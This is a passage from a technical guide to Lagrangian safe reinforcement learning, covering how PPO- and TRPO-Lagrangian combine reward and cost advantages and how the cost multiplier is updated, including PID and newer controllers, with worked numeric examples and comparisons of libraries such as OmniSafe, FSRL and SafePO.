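$$\frac{J_R - \lambda J_C}{1+\lambda} + \beta\,\mathcal{H}, \quad\text{which is equivalent to}\quad J_R - \lambda J_C + (1+\lambda)\,\beta\,\mathcal{H}.$$

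Dividing by $1+\lambda$ shrinks the reward advantage but not an entropy bonus added to the loss afterwards. At $\lambda = 4$, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 therefore has the same weight relative to reward as a coefficient of 0.05 would with no constraint. Without the division, the bonus keeps its weight relative to reward but becomes negligible relative to the cost term as $\lambda$ grows. OmniSafe divides inside the function that returns the advantage, so a bonus added to the loss keeps its full size. FSRL's PPO-Lagrangian avoids the issue because it logs the entropy but leaves it out of the loss.

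The weights also help in reading a training log. Stooke and colleagues write the cost weight as $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which runs from 0 to 1. Multipliers of 50 and 100 look very different on a plot, but their cost weights are 0.98 and 0.99, so reward has almost no weight in the policy update in either case. In one of their runs, with a four-legged robot pressing buttons under a cost limit of 200, a fast multiplier update made $u$ swing between its extremes over the first 500 iterations, and the final return was lower as a result. With a steadier $u$, the robot could learn from reward at every iteration.

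### Where the division came from

In 2019, Ray and colleagues wrote the objective as the plain Lagrangian, without dividing by 1+λ. Stooke and colleagues seem to have been the first to publish the division, in July 2020, and they used it in all their experiments, including those with the ordinary Lagrangian baseline. Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers, so the idea may be older than its publication. When OpenAI announced *Safety Gym*, it released the code behind the 2019 experiments as Safety Starter Agents, and that code probably already contained the division.

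Current libraries divide by default. SafePO combines the advantages in one line and divides by $\lambda + 1$ in the next. FSRL's code credits Stooke and colleagues' algorithm and has a `rescaling` switch that can turn the division off. With several constraints, FSRL divides by one plus the sum of all the multipliers, so the result is still a weighted average.

A formula in a paper or manual is weak evidence of what the code did. OmniSafe's documentation and a comment in its PPO-Lagrangian source file both give the policy objective without the division by 1+λ, but the function below that comment does divide. If a paper gives the plain Lagrangian and uses one of these libraries, its policies were almost certainly trained with the divided version. The division makes no difference for TRPO-Lagrangian but can for PPO-Lagrangian, for the reasons above.

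### Standardising the advantages

Most PPO code standardises advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that the same learning rate suits tasks with very different reward scales. With two advantages, the code can standardise each before combining them, standardise the combined advantage, or do both. Standardising them separately changes what the multiplier means.

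Let $\mu_R, \sigma_R$ and $\mu_C, \sigma_C$ be the means and standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. Combining the standardised versions and multiplying through by $\sigma_R$ gives

$$\sigma_R\left[\frac{\hat A^R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda\,\frac{\hat A^C - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}\right] = \hat A^R - \lambda\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}\,\hat A^C + \text{constant}.$$

The constant hardly matters, because adding the same number to every advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged. (It can change which samples PPO clips.) The agent therefore behaves as if one unit of cost had the price

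$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}.$$

If the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost advantages 0.1, and the code standardises them separately, a multiplier of 0.2 penalises the agent by 1 unit of reward per unit of cost. The robot with three routes needed a penalty between about 0.17 and 0.5, so the multiplier has to lie between about 0.034 and 0.1. A multiplier from code that standardises separately is therefore not comparable with one from code that does not, even on the same task. If the code rescales the reward advantages but only centres the cost advantages, the penalty per unit of cost is $\lambda\sigma_R$.

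Standardising the reward and cost advantages separately lets the same multiplier work when every reward is scaled up. The scaling raises the multiplier needed for the unstandardised advantages, but it also raises $\sigma_R$ by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. Stooke and colleagues get a similar result by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. They tested this on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 and the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three learning curves were nearly identical with the ratio but very different without it, because the multiplier then had to reach a different size in each run.

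The drawback is that $\sigma_C$ changes as the agent learns. When unsafe steps are rare, the standard deviation of the cost advantages grows roughly with the square root of their frequency. If the robot cuts its unsafe steps to a quarter, $\sigma_C$ roughly halves and the effective penalty on cost doubles, even if $\lambda$ stays the same. If the robot becomes more dangerous, the penalty falls. The penalty should move the other way in both cases, so the multiplier has to compensate. How much this harms training probably depends on how quickly the multiplier can change.

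By default, FSRL standardises each advantage within every minibatch, which makes the effective weight on cost noisier still. At the budget of 25, one step in 40 is unsafe, so about one in five random minibatches of 64 steps would contain no unsafe step. The cost advantages in such a minibatch are not all zero, since steps near a hazard also have nonzero ones, but their standard deviation is small, so the rescaling magnifies them, including the critic's errors. FSRL also adds nothing to the standard deviation before dividing by it, so a minibatch with identical cost advantages would produce undefined numbers. Computing the standard deviations once over the whole batch and adding a small constant such as $10^{-8}$ avoids the noise between minibatches and the undefined numbers, but not the slower drift in the effective weight.

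Standardising after combining works differently. Dividing every combined advantage by $1+\lambda$ divides their mean and standard deviation by $1+\lambda$ too, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\hat A/(1+\lambda) - \mu/(1+\lambda)}{\sigma/(1+\lambda)} = \frac{\hat A - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\hat A$ is the undivided combination, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation. Code that standardises the combined advantage gives the same policy update with or without the division by $1+\lambda$, whatever the optimiser, gradient clipping or entropy bonus. It also keeps the penalty per unit of cost at exactly $\lambda$. The simplest choice for a new implementation is to keep both advantages in their original units, combine them, and standardise the result once.

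### The PPO-Lagrangian update

The following pseudocode updates the policy from one batch. The multiplier `lam` is a plain number.

```
adv = (adv_r - lam * adv_c) / (1 + lam)
adv = (adv - mean(adv)) / (std(adv) + 1e-8)    # optional; cancels 1 + lam

for each pass over the batch:
    for each shuffled minibatch mb:
        logp = log_prob(policy, mb.obs, mb.act)
        q    = exp(logp - mb.logp_old)
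        gain = min(q * mb.adv, clip(q, 1 - eps, 1 + eps) * mb.adv)
        loss = -mean(gain) - beta * entropy(policy, mb.obs)
        take one Adam step on loss

    if mean_KL(old_policy, policy) > 1.5 * target_kl:
        stop
```

OmniSafe converts the multiplier to an ordinary number before using it in the advantage. This matters in any framework that computes gradients automatically, because if `lam` were a trainable variable that the policy's optimiser could update, the optimiser could reduce the loss by changing the multiplier instead of the policy's behaviour.

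OmniSafe, FSRL and Stooke and colleagues' algorithm all update the multiplier before the policy, so the multiplier already reflects the batch used for the policy update. OmniSafe's documentation describes the opposite order, but its code updates the multiplier first. Updating the policy first would delay the multiplier's response by one batch.

Implementations differ more seriously in what they clip. The pseudocode clips the combined advantage, as OmniSafe does by passing it to ordinary PPO. FSRL clips only the reward term and leaves the cost term unclipped:

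$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(q_t \hat A^R_t,\ \text{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^R_t\big) - \lambda\, q_t\, \hat A^C_t\Big].$$

Stooke and colleagues clip the reward term and the cost term separately. The natural way to write their cost term is $\max(q_t \hat A^C_t, \text{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat A^C_t)$, with a maximum because the goal is to keep cost low.

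Two actions illustrate the update at $\lambda = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The tempting action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, so its combined advantage is −0.2 and the update lowers its probability. The safe action has the same reward advantage but a cost advantage of −0.5, so its combined advantage is 0.6 and the update raises its probability. The table gives the slope of the objective in $q_t$ once each ratio has left the clipping range. A positive slope pushes the action's probability up.

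| What the objective clips | Tempting action, below 0.8 | Safe action, above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined advantage | 0 | 0 |
| Reward term only | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reward and cost terms separately | 0.2 | 0 |

Clipping the combined advantage removes the incentive to move further from the old policy in both cases. Clipping the terms separately does the same for the safe action and pulls the tempting one back to the edge of the clipping range. If only the reward term is clipped, the cost term keeps pushing both actions further from the old policy, and its push on the tempting action is as strong outside the range as inside it. As $\lambda$ grows, more of the update goes without clipping, PPO's main safeguard, and $\lambda$ is largest when the agent is far over its budget. Moving quickly may benefit the agent then, but the batch becomes less informative about the new policy as it moves away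 from the old one.

Ray and colleagues' paper does not specify which terms they clipped. The Safety Starter Agents code probably clips only the reward term, as FSRL does. Anyone trying to match the 2019 scores should check the policy loss in that code, because clipping the combined advantage gives a slightly different algorithm.

Without clipping on the cost term, the update depends more on early stopping, which estimates the KL divergence between the old and new policies during training and ends the update when the policy has moved too far. Ray and colleagues based their PPO on OpenAI's teaching code, which uses early stopping in place of the other safeguards common in PPO implementations. According to SourcePulse's summary of the *safety-starter-agents* repository, their code leaves out observation normalisation, reward normalisation and clipping of the critic's loss.

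FSRL estimates the divergence by averaging the old log-probability minus the new one over the batch's actions. It stops the update if the estimate exceeds 0.03, which is 1.5 times the target of 0.02, but it checks this only after a full pass over the data. With 20,000 steps and minibatches of 64, a pass contains more than 300 gradient steps, so the policy can move well beyond the limit before the first check.

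FSRL also averages the estimate over the whole pass, including the early minibatches, when the policy had barely changed. If the policy moves at a steady speed, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance it has moved, and its average over the first pass is about a third of its final value. An average of 0.03 then corresponds to a final divergence of about 0.09. Measuring the divergence on the whole batch at the end of each pass, as in the pseudocode, gives the true final value with little extra computation. For tighter control, the code can also check every few dozen minibatches.

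Early stopping can also cut short the critics' training if they share a loop with the policy, as they do in FSRL. This is most likely just after a sharp change in the multiplier, when the policy moves fastest. Training the critics in a separate loop avoids the problem.

### The TRPO-Lagrangian update

TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same combined advantage but replaces the clipped objective and the many Adam steps with a single step of controlled size:

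```
adv = (adv_r - lam * adv_c) / (1 + lam)        # division optional here

L(theta) = mean(exp(logp_theta - logp_old) * adv)
D(theta) = mean_KL(old_policy, policy_theta)
g        = gradient of L at theta_old
Hv(v)    = gradient of (gradient of D · v) at theta_old + damping * v

# conjugate gradient: solve H x = g
x = 0;  r = g;  p = g
repeat 10 times:
    z     = Hv(p)
    a     = (r · r) / (p · z)
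    x     = x + a * p
    r_new = r - a * z
    p     = r_new + (r_new · r_new) / (r · r) * p
    r     = r_new

step = sqrt(2 * delta / (x · Hv(x))) * x

# line search
for j = 0, 1, ..., 9:
    theta = theta_old + 0.8^j * step
    if D(theta) <= delta and L(theta) > L(theta_old):
        accept theta and stop
if no theta passed: keep theta_old
```

In the conjugate gradient loop, `r` is the remaining error, $g - Hx$. Each round moves `x` the best distance along a search direction `p`, recomputes the error, and picks a new direction that does not undo earlier progress. An exact answer could take as many rounds as the policy has parameters, but about ten usually give a good enough `x`. The function `Hv` computes the product of $H$ with a vector by differentiating the divergence twice. The damping term, a small multiple of the vector, keeps the calculation stable when the divergence barely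 changes in some directions.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ has no effect on the TRPO update, even when conjugate gradient stops after ten rounds. If $g$ is five times larger, `r`, `p` and `x` are five times larger in every round, because `a` and the other ratio are unchanged. The line search is also unaffected, since it checks only the divergence and whether `L` has increased. The division may matter in code that ends the loop when the error falls below a fixed threshold, because a smaller gradient reaches the threshold sooner.

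TRPO's step length doesn't depend on the scale of the gradient, which causes a problem near the optimum. When the policy is the best one within the budget and $\lambda$ is right, the reward gradient and $\lambda$ times the cost gradient cancel, so the true combined gradient is zero and the gradient measured on a batch is almost all sampling noise. TRPO still scales the step to use the full divergence limit $\delta$, so the policy keeps taking full-length steps in more or less random directions. Adam handles this better because noisy gradients that point in different directions cancel in its running average, which shortens its steps. A TRPO-Lagrangian agent whose return and cost keep jittering late in training may need a larger batch or a smaller $\delta$.

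The line search compares the new policy with the old one on the combined advantage alone. It doesn't check whether the cost stays within the budget or goes down. Suppose the average cost is already over the budget, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and a proposed step raises the average reward term by 0.02 and the average cost term by 0.03. The combined change is $(0.02 - 0.5 \times 0.03)/1.5$, or about +0.003, so the line search accepts the step even though the estimated cost rises. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined change would be negative, and the line search would shorten or reject the step. Constrained Policy Optimization, by contrast, includes the cost limit as a constraint when it computes the step.

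A developer could add a test that rejects any step predicted to raise cost while the agent is over budget. This could well make the agent safer during training, but the algorithm would no longer be TRPO-Lagrangian, and anyone using it as a baseline would need to report the change. Developers can keep the algorithm unchanged and instead log the predicted change in the cost term next to the change in `L` at every accepted step. If the predicted cost keeps rising while the agent is over budget, the multiplier is still too small for the line search to reject those steps.

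## Updating the multiplier from measured episode costs

The policy update treats $\lambda$ as a fixed number. Once per batch, the algorithm changes that number with one line:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average total cost of the episodes that finished in the batch, $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is the multiplier's learning rate. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda$ is $d - J_C$, so this line is one step of gradient descent on $\lambda$, the minimisation in the max-min problem. Without the floor at zero, the multiplier could become negative for a very safe agent, which would reward it for entering hazards.

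Take $\eta = 0.01$, a budget of 25 and a multiplier that starts at zero. The costs are invented.

| Batch | Episode cost | Cost minus budget | Change in λ | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 55 | 30 | +0.30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | +0.15 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | −0.10 | 0.70 |

The multiplier lags behind the cost. It is 0.35 when the robot spends 60 steps per episode in hazards and 0.70 when it spends 15. It keeps rising until the cost falls to the budget, so it is highest at that point. For the robot with three routes, any multiplier between about 0.17 and 0.5 produced the short detour, so 0.70 pushes the robot toward the wide detour, which has a cost of 5. Each batch at that cost lowers $\lambda$ by 0.20, so $\lambda$ takes about two more batches to return to the right range. Until then, the robot gives up return for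 safety that the budget does not require.

### Why the update uses measured costs

The cost critic predicts discounted future cost, so its average prediction can't be compared directly with the budget. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that comparison would keep $\lambda$ at zero until the robot spent about 250 steps per episode in hazards.

Converting the budget to discounted units fixes the mismatch but not the critic's errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), which trains agents from camera images, reports that the critic's bias alone was enough to prevent safe policies when $\lambda$ was set from the critic's estimates. Standard corrections for the bias did not help. Setting $\lambda$ from the measured, undiscounted cost of each training episode worked, provided the learning rate was low enough. If $\lambda$ depends on a critic that underestimates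 cost, the error both misleads the policy and lowers $\lambda$. That method learns from stored old data, where critic bias tends to be worse than in PPO or TRPO, so the problem may be milder for them. Still, the measured totals take no extra work to collect, and they are already in the units of the budget.

Measured episode costs are also noisy. For the policy that costs 100 in one episode out of four, the standard error was about 8 over 30 episodes and 19 over five, so at $\eta = 0.01$ noise alone moves $\lambda$ by around 0.08 or 0.19 per update, respectively. If no episode finishes in a batch, the code should leave $\lambda$ unchanged. Recording a cost of zero instead would lower $\lambda$ by 0.25. Hou and colleagues measure the cost per step instead of per episode, which avoids the problem of unfinished episodes but makes every violation about 1,000 times smaller in a 1,000-step task,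 so the learning rate has to be about 1,000 times larger to have the same effect.

### Clipping at zero or a softplus

The program has to clip the stored multiplier at zero, not just the copy used in the policy update. Suppose it stores an unclipped running sum, and the robot barely moves for its first 25 batches, with an episode cost of 5. The sum falls to −5. When the robot learns to reach goals and its cost jumps to 60, the sum rises by 0.35 per batch, so the policy update applies no penalty for hazards for 14 more batches.

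Some code avoids clipping at zero by storing an unrestricted parameter $\rho$ and computing $\lambda = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, the softplus function, which is always positive. The slope of the softplus is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, and a plain gradient step on $\rho$ includes that slope twice, once in the gradient and once in converting back to $\lambda$. Compared with the clipped rule, the same violation moves $\lambda$ about 40% as far at $\lambda = 1$, 9% as far at 0.35 and 0.01% as far at 0.01, so a softplus multiplier that starts near zero hardly reacts. Adam rescales small gradients and offsets part of this slowdown, but from a start of $\lambda = 0.001$, $\rho$ still has to climb from −6.9 to 0 before $\lambda$ reaches 0.69. Starting near $\lambda = 1$ avoids most of the delay, but the delay returns after a long safe period because $\rho$ has no lower bound.

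### Plain gradient steps or Adam

SafePO starts $\lambda$ at 0.001 and updates it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.035. On the first update, the gradient's magnitude cancels between Adam's two running averages, leaving only its sign. $\lambda$ therefore rises by 0.035 to 0.036 whether the cost is 26 or 260.

With these settings, the five costs in the table give multipliers of 0.036, 0.071, 0.103, 0.130 and 0.148. The multiplier still rises at the last step, when the cost is already 10 below the budget, because Adam averages recent gradients and the early violations outweigh the new measurement. If the cost stayed at 15, $\lambda$ would keep rising for three more batches. Adam therefore lags more than the plain rule, but its steps don't depend on the units of cost, so one learning rate works reasonably well for tasks with budgets of 25 and 400.

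The plain update and Adam need different learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.035 and a cost of 60, a plain step adds about 1.2 to $\lambda$, 35 times as much as an Adam step. A paper's formulas do not always show which version it used. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) gives the plain rule with $\eta = 0.035$, but its experiments ran in OmniSafe, which has a separate setting for the multiplier's optimiser, so they probably used Adam.

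### Order, upper limit and several constraints

If the program updates $\lambda$ first, the five policy updates in the table use 0.35, 0.65, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70. If it updates the policy first, they use 0, 0.35, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.80. The first policy update then ignores cost, and the fifth still uses 0.80 although $\lambda$ is about to fall to 0.70. This one-batch delay can make oscillations grow, as the next part shows.

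Many implementations also cap $\lambda$. Hou and colleagues use 50, and Spoor and colleagues use 100. The policy update is nearly the same for all multipliers that large, so a cap mainly shortens the time $\lambda$ takes to fall back. At $\eta = 0.01$ and a cost 20 below the budget, a multiplier of 100 needs 500 updates to return to zero, which is longer than the 333-update run of the Point robot in 2019. If the cap is lower than the multiplier the agent needs, the agent will settle above the budget. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.035, a cap of 100 has no effect in a run of 500 updates, since $\lambda$ can rise by only about 17.5.

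With several constraints, each gets its own multiplier, budget, episode totals and cost critic:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta_i(\hat J_{C_i} - d_i)\big).$$

Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, so each could have its own budget and multiplier, but Ray and colleagues combine them into a single cost. With one budget of 25, a robot can use all of it on hazards or on wrong buttons. Separate budgets prevent that but make the multipliers harder to keep steady. If one swerve would avoid two kinds of object, failing to swerve raises both multipliers, and the robot is penalized roughly twice for the same mistake. OmniSafe's documentation lists difficulty handling several costs directly among the weaknesses of Lagrangian methods.

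An extreme version uses a neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes oscillation worse, partly because the network also raises the multiplier in safe areas near a hazard. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to reduce the oscillation.

### Why cost and multiplier swing

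Stooke and colleagues explain the swings with control theory. A controller measures an error and sets an input that should reduce it, as a thermostat does with a heater. If we ignore the floor at zero, the multiplier is its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all past violations. This is integral control, which is known to oscillate.

A simple model shows why. Let $\lambda^*$ be the price at which the cost stays level, and suppose each policy update lowers the cost by $\kappa$ times the amount by which $\lambda$ exceeds $\lambda^*$. Then

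$$J_{k+1} - J_k = -\kappa\,(\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda^*), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k = \eta\,(J_k - d).$$

The episode cost and the multiplier $\lambda$ affect each other like the position and velocity of a spring, so both oscillate. $\lambda$ rises fastest when the cost is highest. It peaks as the cost falls through the limit, which pushes the cost further down, and it falls fastest when the cost is lowest. $\lambda$ therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues observed this 90-degree shift with the four-legged Doggo robot on a button-pressing task, where the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. They saw oscillation, or overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most Safety Gym environments.

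With $\kappa = 10$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda^* = 0.3$, the episode cost of a run that starts at the budget with $\lambda = 0$ swings between about 15 and 35, with a period of about 20 updates. Quadrupling $\eta$ halves both the size and the period of the swings. In a Doggo goal task with a cost limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues also found that raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the return fell at the highest rates.

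In this model, updating $\lambda$ before the policy, as in the equations above, keeps the swings at a constant size. If the policy update uses the old $\lambda$ instead, each cycle is about 2.6 times as large as the one before. Real training has some damping, so the swings may not grow in practice, but there is little reason to update the policy first.

The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods avoid this interaction by making the multiplier change much more slowly than the policy, and RCPO does the same. Stooke and colleagues object that a slow multiplier may allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

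### Adding proportional and derivative terms

A PID controller adds two terms to the integral. The proportional term reacts to the current violation, and the derivative term reacts to how fast the cost is rising. With $(x)_+$ short for $\max(0, x)$, Stooke and colleagues compute

$$\Delta = \hat J_C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow (I + \Delta)_+, \qquad \partial = (\hat J_C - \hat J_{C,\text{prev}})_+,$$
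$$\lambda = \big(K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)_+.$$

Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives back the ordinary rule with $\eta = K_I$. For the five costs in the table, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 0.02$ give:

| Episode cost | Integral term | Proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

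The multiplier is high while the robot is far over its cost limit, peaks on the second batch and falls with the cost. In the oscillating model, this proportional term shrinks the swings by about a tenth per update, leaving a tenth of their original size after one cycle. At a $K_P$ of about 0.053, the model no longer oscillates.

Stooke and colleagues derive the damping more generally. For parameters $x$ that minimise an objective $f$ under a constraint $g(x) = 0$ in continuous time, the proportional term turns the learning dynamics into

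$$\ddot x + \big(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^\top\big)\,\dot x + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the integral and proportional strengths. The matrix in front of the velocity $\dot x$ acts as friction. The added part $\beta\nabla g\nabla g^\top$ can never be negative in any direction, so it can only increase the friction.

With proportional control alone, $\lambda$ is positive only while the cost exceeds the budget, so an agent that needs a positive $\lambda$ to meet the budget would settle above the budget. The integral term keeps $\lambda$ at the value the agent needs when the cost equals the budget.

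The derivative term counts only increases in cost, so it does not lower $\lambda$ when the cost is falling. When the cost is below the budget but rising, the derivative term is positive while the proportional term is negative. The published algorithm starts $\hat J_{C,\text{prev}}$ at zero, so the first update counts the entire measured cost as an increase. Skipping the derivative term on that update avoids a spike in $\lambda$.

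The proportional and derivative terms both react directly to noise in the measured cost, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed them with running averages that kept 95% and 90% of the old value, respectively. They also took the derivative over 15 iterations instead of one. Their batches held 13,312 steps, or about 13 finished episodes. Their listed settings include a cost scaling of 1/10, so their gains may not carry over unchanged to code that uses raw costs.

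### What the PID experiments found

The experiments add the controller to PPO. On the Doggo button task, the ordinary multiplier update with $K_I = 0.01$ oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits, and returns stayed good.

On the harder Doggo goal task, Stooke and colleagues varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 and 1. With either positive $K_P$, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once $K_I$ exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to a $K_I$ of about 0.1. They also summed the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit at each iteration, averaging four runs per setting. In all four environments tested this way (PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoButton1 and DoggoGoal2), proportional control reduced this total when $K_I$ was below 0.1. Above that, the integral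 term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

The ordinary rule can also suppress oscillations with a high $K_I$, but this lowers the return. The Doggo button run whose cost weight jumped between its extremes used $K_I = 0.1$, and after 40 million steps its return was lower than with $K_I = 0.001$ plus a proportional term. On the same task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The derivative term also made the cost rise more gradually toward the new limit when the experimenters raised the limit during training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1.

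### Keeping the meaning of λ fixed across reward scales

PID control does not remove the dependence on reward scale. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the starting value of $\lambda$ and all three gains have to grow by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues avoid this with the rescaled cost gradient from the last section, which makes the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = (1-u)\,\nabla_\theta J_R - u\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta J_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_C\rVert}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

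This $\beta$ is unrelated to the damping strength above. At $\lambda = 1$ the reward and cost gradients have the same length, so 1 is a natural starting value, although the paper's runs started at 0. The scaling also worked with the ordinary integral rule on the Doggo goal task, so it does not need a PID controller. An alternative based on how far reward-only and cost-only updates would move the policy also worked, but its results were less uniform.

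The main PID experiments leave $\beta$ at 1, so their improvements come from the controller alone. When the scaling is on, $\lambda$ no longer measures reward per unit of cost, which is also true when the advantages are standardised separately. The ratio can also become very large when the agent is almost always safe and its cost gradient is mostly noise, which is probably the reason for smoothing it with a running average.

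### Later tests and newer controllers

Not every group has found that PID control helps. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between TRPO-Lagrangian with and without a PID controller, even after considerable tuning. On a car goal task, both earned a return of 2.91. The mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without.

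Spoor and colleagues compared the ordinary update rule with the PID version on eight tasks with two cost limits each, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run, and found that neither was consistently better. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the ordinary rule ended at a cost of 9.1 and the PID version at 27.5. On PointCircle1 with a limit of 25, both met the limit, and PID had the higher return, 46.1 against 41.8. But their proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, with no derivative term. At a violation of 35, that proportional term adds only 0.0035 to a multiplier that starts at 1, so it provides almost no damping. The smallest $K_P$ in the main Doggo experiments was 0.25. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one configuration. Their result is better evidence about a very slow controller than about PID control in general, but it does show how easily a badly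 tuned PID controller can fail. *CSPO* (2026) identifies the extra settings as the method's drawback.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that adding a proportional term to the multiplier update is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, a classical method that adds a quadratic penalty for violations. That method's guarantees therefore also apply here, but only when each multiplier update follows a single first-order step on the model. PPO takes many steps per batch and TRPO uses second derivatives, so the guarantees don't apply to either.

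Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a controller that follows a moving target. The target starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the budget, so the multiplier does not try to remove a large early violation at once. An estimator also tracks disturbances, such as the changes in cost that come from the policy's own learning. Over five seeds, the share of training the agents spent over the budget was:

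| Policy update and task | Ordinary λ | PID | Moving target and estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |

Results often varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between seeds, so the gaps between the ordinary rule and PID are mostly within the noise, but the new controller's advantage is clearer. In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, removing the moving target raised the share from 33% to 65%, and removing the estimator raised it to 54%, so the target seems to matter more than the estimator.

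Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the multiplier's learning rate. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so minimising it exactly sets $\lambda$ to zero when the cost is under the budget and to its cap when the cost is over. They add a quadratic term and a term that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. The minimum then moves smoothly with the cost, and a short numerical search finds it. The multiplier can become positive before the average cost reaches the budget. They solve for $\lambda$ after the policy update and use it in the next iteration, which brings back the one-batch delay. The method also needs three other hyperparameters in place of the learning rate. On HASARD, a set of tasks with first-person camera images, their PPO version stayed within the budget and got a higher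 reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings.

Hou and colleagues address wind-up, which happens when the integral keeps growing while $\lambda$ sits at its cap, so that $\lambda$ stays high long after the cost has come down. Their controller stops adding to the integral when $\lambda$ is at a limit and the error would push it further out. Their formula also adds all three terms to the previous $\lambda$ instead of computing $\lambda$ afresh. Because $\lambda$ accumulates these terms, $K_P$ acts as the integral gain and $K_D$ as the proportional one, so gains from one form will not work in the other.

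### Reading the multiplier in a training log

When the multiplier grows without limit, its plot rises steadily while the cost stays flat above the budget and the return falls. With plain steps at $\eta = 0.01$ and a budget of 25, a cost stuck at 35 adds 0.1 to the multiplier per update. The budget may be impossible to meet. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that the multiplier grows without bound for starting states from which no sequence of actions keeps the risk within its limit. Training once with the reward advantage set to zero tests this. If the lowest cost reached is above the budget, no multiplier can help, and the remedy is a larger budget or an easier task. If cost-only training gets below the budget, the fault is probably in the cost signal. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained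 Optimization* (2024) notes that the approach assumes a higher multiplier leads to a lower cost. A cost critic that predicts nothing, or a cost advantage with the wrong sign, breaks that assumption. Capping the multiplier limits the damage until the cause is fixed.

A multiplier stuck at zero is correct if the cost is under the budget. The constraint is then not limiting the agent, and its return should match that of ordinary PPO or TRPO. If the cost is over the budget and $\lambda$ is still zero, the update is probably receiving a wrong number. Common causes are a batch with no finished episodes, a discounted or per-step cost compared with a per-episode budget, and code that never reads the cost from the `info` dictionary. Printing $\hat J_C$ and $d$ just before the update usually shows whether this is the problem. If both numbers are right, the stored sum or $\rho$ has probably drifted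 far below zero during an early safe period, and the code should keep it above a floor.

When the multiplier oscillates, it peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, a regular lag that noise doesn't produce. The oscillations are easiest to see in single runs, because averaging seeds that are out of phase flattens them. The cost rate also hides them, since, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a run that swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. The simplest fixes are to update $\lambda$ before the policy and to turn off Adam's averaging of past gradients for the multiplier. If the oscillations remain, the next step is to add a proportional term, starting small and raising it until the cost settles. Raising $\eta$ also shrinks the oscillations, but $\eta$ is too high if the weight on cost, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, starts jumping between its extremes from one update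 to the next.

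## Building reward-constrained policy optimization with a single critic

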